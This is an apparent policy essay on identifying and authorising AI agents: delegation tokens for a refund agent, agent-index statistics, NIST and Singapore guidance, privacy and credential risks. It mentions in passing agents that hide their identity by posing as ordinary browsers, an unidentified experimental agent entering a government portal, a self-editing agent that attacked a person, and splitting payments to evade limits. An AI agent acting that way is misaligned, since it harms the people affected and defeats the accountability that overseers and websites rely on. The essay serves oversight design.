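1. The employee logs in with an identity provider, a company such as Google that vouches for people when they sign in to other services. The provider issues a signed token saying who the employee is.
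2. The employee registers the refund agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which contains its identifier and perhaps a description of what it can do.
3. The employee signs a delegation token, which states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. It also contains fingerprints of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the payment company. The company checks the signatures, the limits and the expiry date, and whether the employee has withdrawn the permission.

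Now suppose the refund agent decides that a buyer is owed $90 and hands the job to a separate payment agent. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the same login technology, has rules for this step. A service must check the whole chain, and no link may pass on more permission than it received. The chain for this refund could be:

| Who gives permission | Who receives it | What it allows |
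|---|---|---|
| The employee | The refund agent | Refunds of up to $200 each, until 31 December |
| The refund agent | The payment agent | One refund of up to $90 on order 5512, within ten minutes |

If the payment agent requests a $900 refund, the payment company can see that the permission covers only $90 and refuse. The larger refund would need another signed permission from the supervisor. If somebody later disputes the $90 payment, the payment company can trace a chain of signatures back to the employee.

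The limits have to be precise enough for a computer to check. South and colleagues consider instructions in ordinary language too ambiguous to rely on, since people and models may disagree about what counts as "sensitive data". They suggest that a model translate the instructions into exact rules for a person to approve. That person could still miss a mistake in the translation.

A valid chain also doesn't show that the buyer deserved the money. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, warn that individually permitted steps can add up to a result that nobody approved. Splitting the $900 refund into payments of $180 would still get around the employee's limit. To prevent this, the employee would have to limit the total for each order as well as each payment.

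Signed permissions could also simplify some legal disputes. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business can be responsible for what its agent does if a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission, even when it had none. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents. With signed permissions, an outsider could check the agent's authority instead of judging by appearances. The marketplace would find it hard to deny authorising a $150 refund, and a payment company that ignored a $90 limit would struggle to blame the marketplace.

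### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of an academic survey, provides the best evidence on current practice. It covers 30 prominent agents publicly available at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

| What the public information showed | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
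| The developer publishes a stable browser label and network addresses, so websites can recognise the agent | 7 |
| The agent presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| The agent signs its requests cryptographically | 1 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| No clear statement of how it behaves on websites | 16 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just the model | 4 |

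Seven of the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers. At least one other researcher checked each entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but only 23% responded, with substantive comments on only four of the agents.

The researchers didn't test how the agents behaved. Some may identify themselves in ways their developers haven't documented, and others may not behave as documented. The index also leaves out products that companies use only internally, such as the experimental model that got into the Medicare portal. But a website owner trying to recognise an agent usually has to rely on the same public information.

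ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. A website can check each signature against a key that OpenAI has published, to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent and not from a program imitating it. The signature identifies only the product, so the website would still have to ask OpenAI which customer was using it. If OpenAI's experimental agent had signed its requests in the same way, Services Australia could have identified OpenAI in June by reading its own logs.

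An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, which gives developers a reason not to identify their agents. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant, and so needn't follow a website's rules for automated visitors. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that websites could reward identification, for example by letting identified agents skip the puzzles meant to keep out bots.

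### Official work in the United States and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out what to recommend. In February 2026 it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, which mostly asks questions. What information should an agent's identity contain? How can an organisation link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation, so that nobody can later deny them? The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a talk in November. At that point NIST was still planning a project to demonstrate the technology. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments but offers no practice guide yet. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and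 "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which has replaced "AI" in most of the text.)

The project will start with agents that companies use internally and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. That could help the marketplace keep track of its refund agent, but it wouldn't have helped Shambaugh or Services Australia, who both had to deal with somebody else's agent.

In its framework for agentic AI, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority treats identity as one of the main ways to limit risk before an agent starts work. It calls on organisations to track each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it.

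Singapore also convened the researchers, companies and government institutes behind the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Under the auditability principle, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, while it runs and afterwards. Developers should design the logs, and deployers should protect them and monitor them for problems.

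When several agents work together, the principle makes whoever operates the "orchestration layer" responsible for keeping their records coherent, including across organisations. The orchestration layer is the software that divides up the work and passes tasks between agents. If the marketplace runs software that sends each complaint to an eligibility agent and then a payment agent, it would have to make sure their logs fit together, even if other companies supply the agents. This is sensible because the operator sees every handoff. But two companies' agents may also deal with each other directly, without an orchestration layer, and then it's unclear who is responsible for the records. The principles also have no legal force, so a company that ignores them faces no penalty unless a law or contract adopts them.

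### Loss of anonymity

Some people have good reasons not to link their names to an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that less anonymity could endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. It suggests using a trusted intermediary that knows who owns each agent and reveals the name only for a good reason, much as internet providers can identify customers in a criminal investigation. An intermediary could have passed Shambaugh's complaint to MJ Rathbun's operator on the first day without telling him who the operator was, and could have given the name to a court if Shambaugh had sued.

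An intermediary's records would also attract thieves and overreaching governments, and somebody would have to decide who may request a name and on what grounds. Chan, Wei and colleagues leave those questions open.

Even if an identifier doesn't include a name, websites could use it to follow an agent around the internet, as they do with cookies, and learn its owner's habits. In the scheme that South and colleagues propose, the identity provider could do the same. One remedy is to give the agent a different pseudonym at each website. But then two websites attacked by the same agent couldn't tell that from the identifiers, and recognizing a repeat attacker is one of the main purposes of identifiers. The websites would have to ask the provider, which would need to keep the records that raised the privacy objection.

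### Agents that people run themselves

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run an agent on their own computer, with no deployer to issue an identifier. For operators who want an identifier, getting one is mostly a practical problem. *IDs for AI Systems* points to Let's Encrypt, a service that automated getting security certificates for websites, and suggests a similar service for agents. South and colleagues say their signed permissions would also work for agents that people host themselves.

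Operators who don't want an identifier are harder to deal with, because somebody has to refuse service to their agents. A payment company can do this fairly easily, since it already checks who its customers are. A public website that doesn't identify its visitors would first have to tell people and agents apart, and some agents present themselves as ordinary browsers. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests restricting visitors who have no identifier and fail a test for being human. That will work less well as agents get better at passing such tests.

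Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend limited experiments with identifiers rather than making them compulsory everywhere. The experiments would start where agents could do the most damage, such as in moving large sums of money or contacting people. Agents without identifiers would still have access to services, perhaps with tighter limits. I expect identifiers to reach commercial agents like the marketplace's long before they reach anonymous hobby projects.

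### Stolen and shared credentials

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on the responses to the concept paper, warns that the common practice of letting an agent log in with a person's password creates gaps in accountability. If the marketplace's employee lets the agent do this, the payment company's log will show the employee's name whether the employee or the agent sent the $900. Long-lived access keys have a similar weakness, because anyone who finds a key can use it.

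A stolen identifier could be worse than none, because it would provide convincing evidence against the wrong person. *IDs for AI Systems* warns of false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed, and says an identifier should probably never be the only evidence. NIST recommends giving each agent its own credentials, with narrow permissions and short lifetimes. An agent can also prove it holds a secret key without sending the key to anyone, so a thief who intercepts its access token can't use it.

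None of this stops an owner from lending an agent's credentials to somebody else. But lending harms accountability less than theft does, because the identifier still leads to the owner, who chose to lend the credentials and can be asked why.

### Owners in name only

A company could meet a requirement for named owners by putting a junior employee's name on every agent. If that employee can't switch the agents off or change their permissions, a seller who loses out because of an agent can blame the employee, who had no way to prevent the loss.

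Asking the owner to approve more actions may not help. NIST compares constant permission requests from agents to an attack on login systems in which criminals send so many requests that the victim eventually taps "approve". People who get too many requests from an agent may also start approving them without reading, and their approvals would then mean as little as the Cigna physicians' did.

A better rule would be to name someone who can set the agent's limits, withdraw its permissions and stop it, and require approval only for the riskiest actions. The company should also be on record. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that managers and the employer may share responsibility with the employee who uses an agent. A company can also still answer for a payment after the employee has left.

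### Keeping the version and the owner up to date

An agent's identifier can stay the same while its model, instructions or owner changes. Of the proposals, *Binding Agent ID* (2025) addresses this most fully. It uses a fingerprint of the agent's program as the agent's identity and ties that identity to an operator, who proves who they are with biometrics. Changing the program changes the fingerprint, so nobody can secretly substitute different code.

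| Proposal | Does it fix the version? | Does it fix the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| *IDs for AI Systems* | Yes, the system part changes with the model | Only if the deployer adds the owner or keeps a private record |
| *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | Only if a certificate covers it | Yes, through identity binding |
| South and colleagues | Only if the agent's token states the version | Yes, through the user's signed permission |
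| *Binding Agent ID* | Yes, for the agent's program and configuration | Yes, through biometrics |

*AI Identity* (2026) describes another proposal, AIMS, whose credentials link an agent to a human or organisational owner.

Even a fingerprint of the whole program could miss an important change. Many agents send their questions to a model on a developer's servers, and an agent's program stays the same when the developer updates that model, so the developer would have to report the update. The Singapore Consensus's companion report asks developers to report material changes, such as fine-tuning, and says these should trigger a new check of the agent's credentials.

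It is unclear what counts as a new version of an agent that, like MJ Rathbun, can edit its own instructions. Issuing a new identifier for every edit might mean dozens in a week, but an identifier that never changed would not show edits that might explain the attack. One solution is to keep the same instance identifier and attach a protected change history, which MJ Rathbun's operator could have kept with git.

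Owners change too. The employee may leave, or the marketplace may sell its customer-service business. A seller who disputes a payment from March needs to know who owned the agent and which version was running then, so the issuer has to keep old entries when it adds new ones. *IDs for AI Systems* doesn't set a retention period, but suggests that it could depend on the use and notes that financial institutions already have to keep records for fixed periods.
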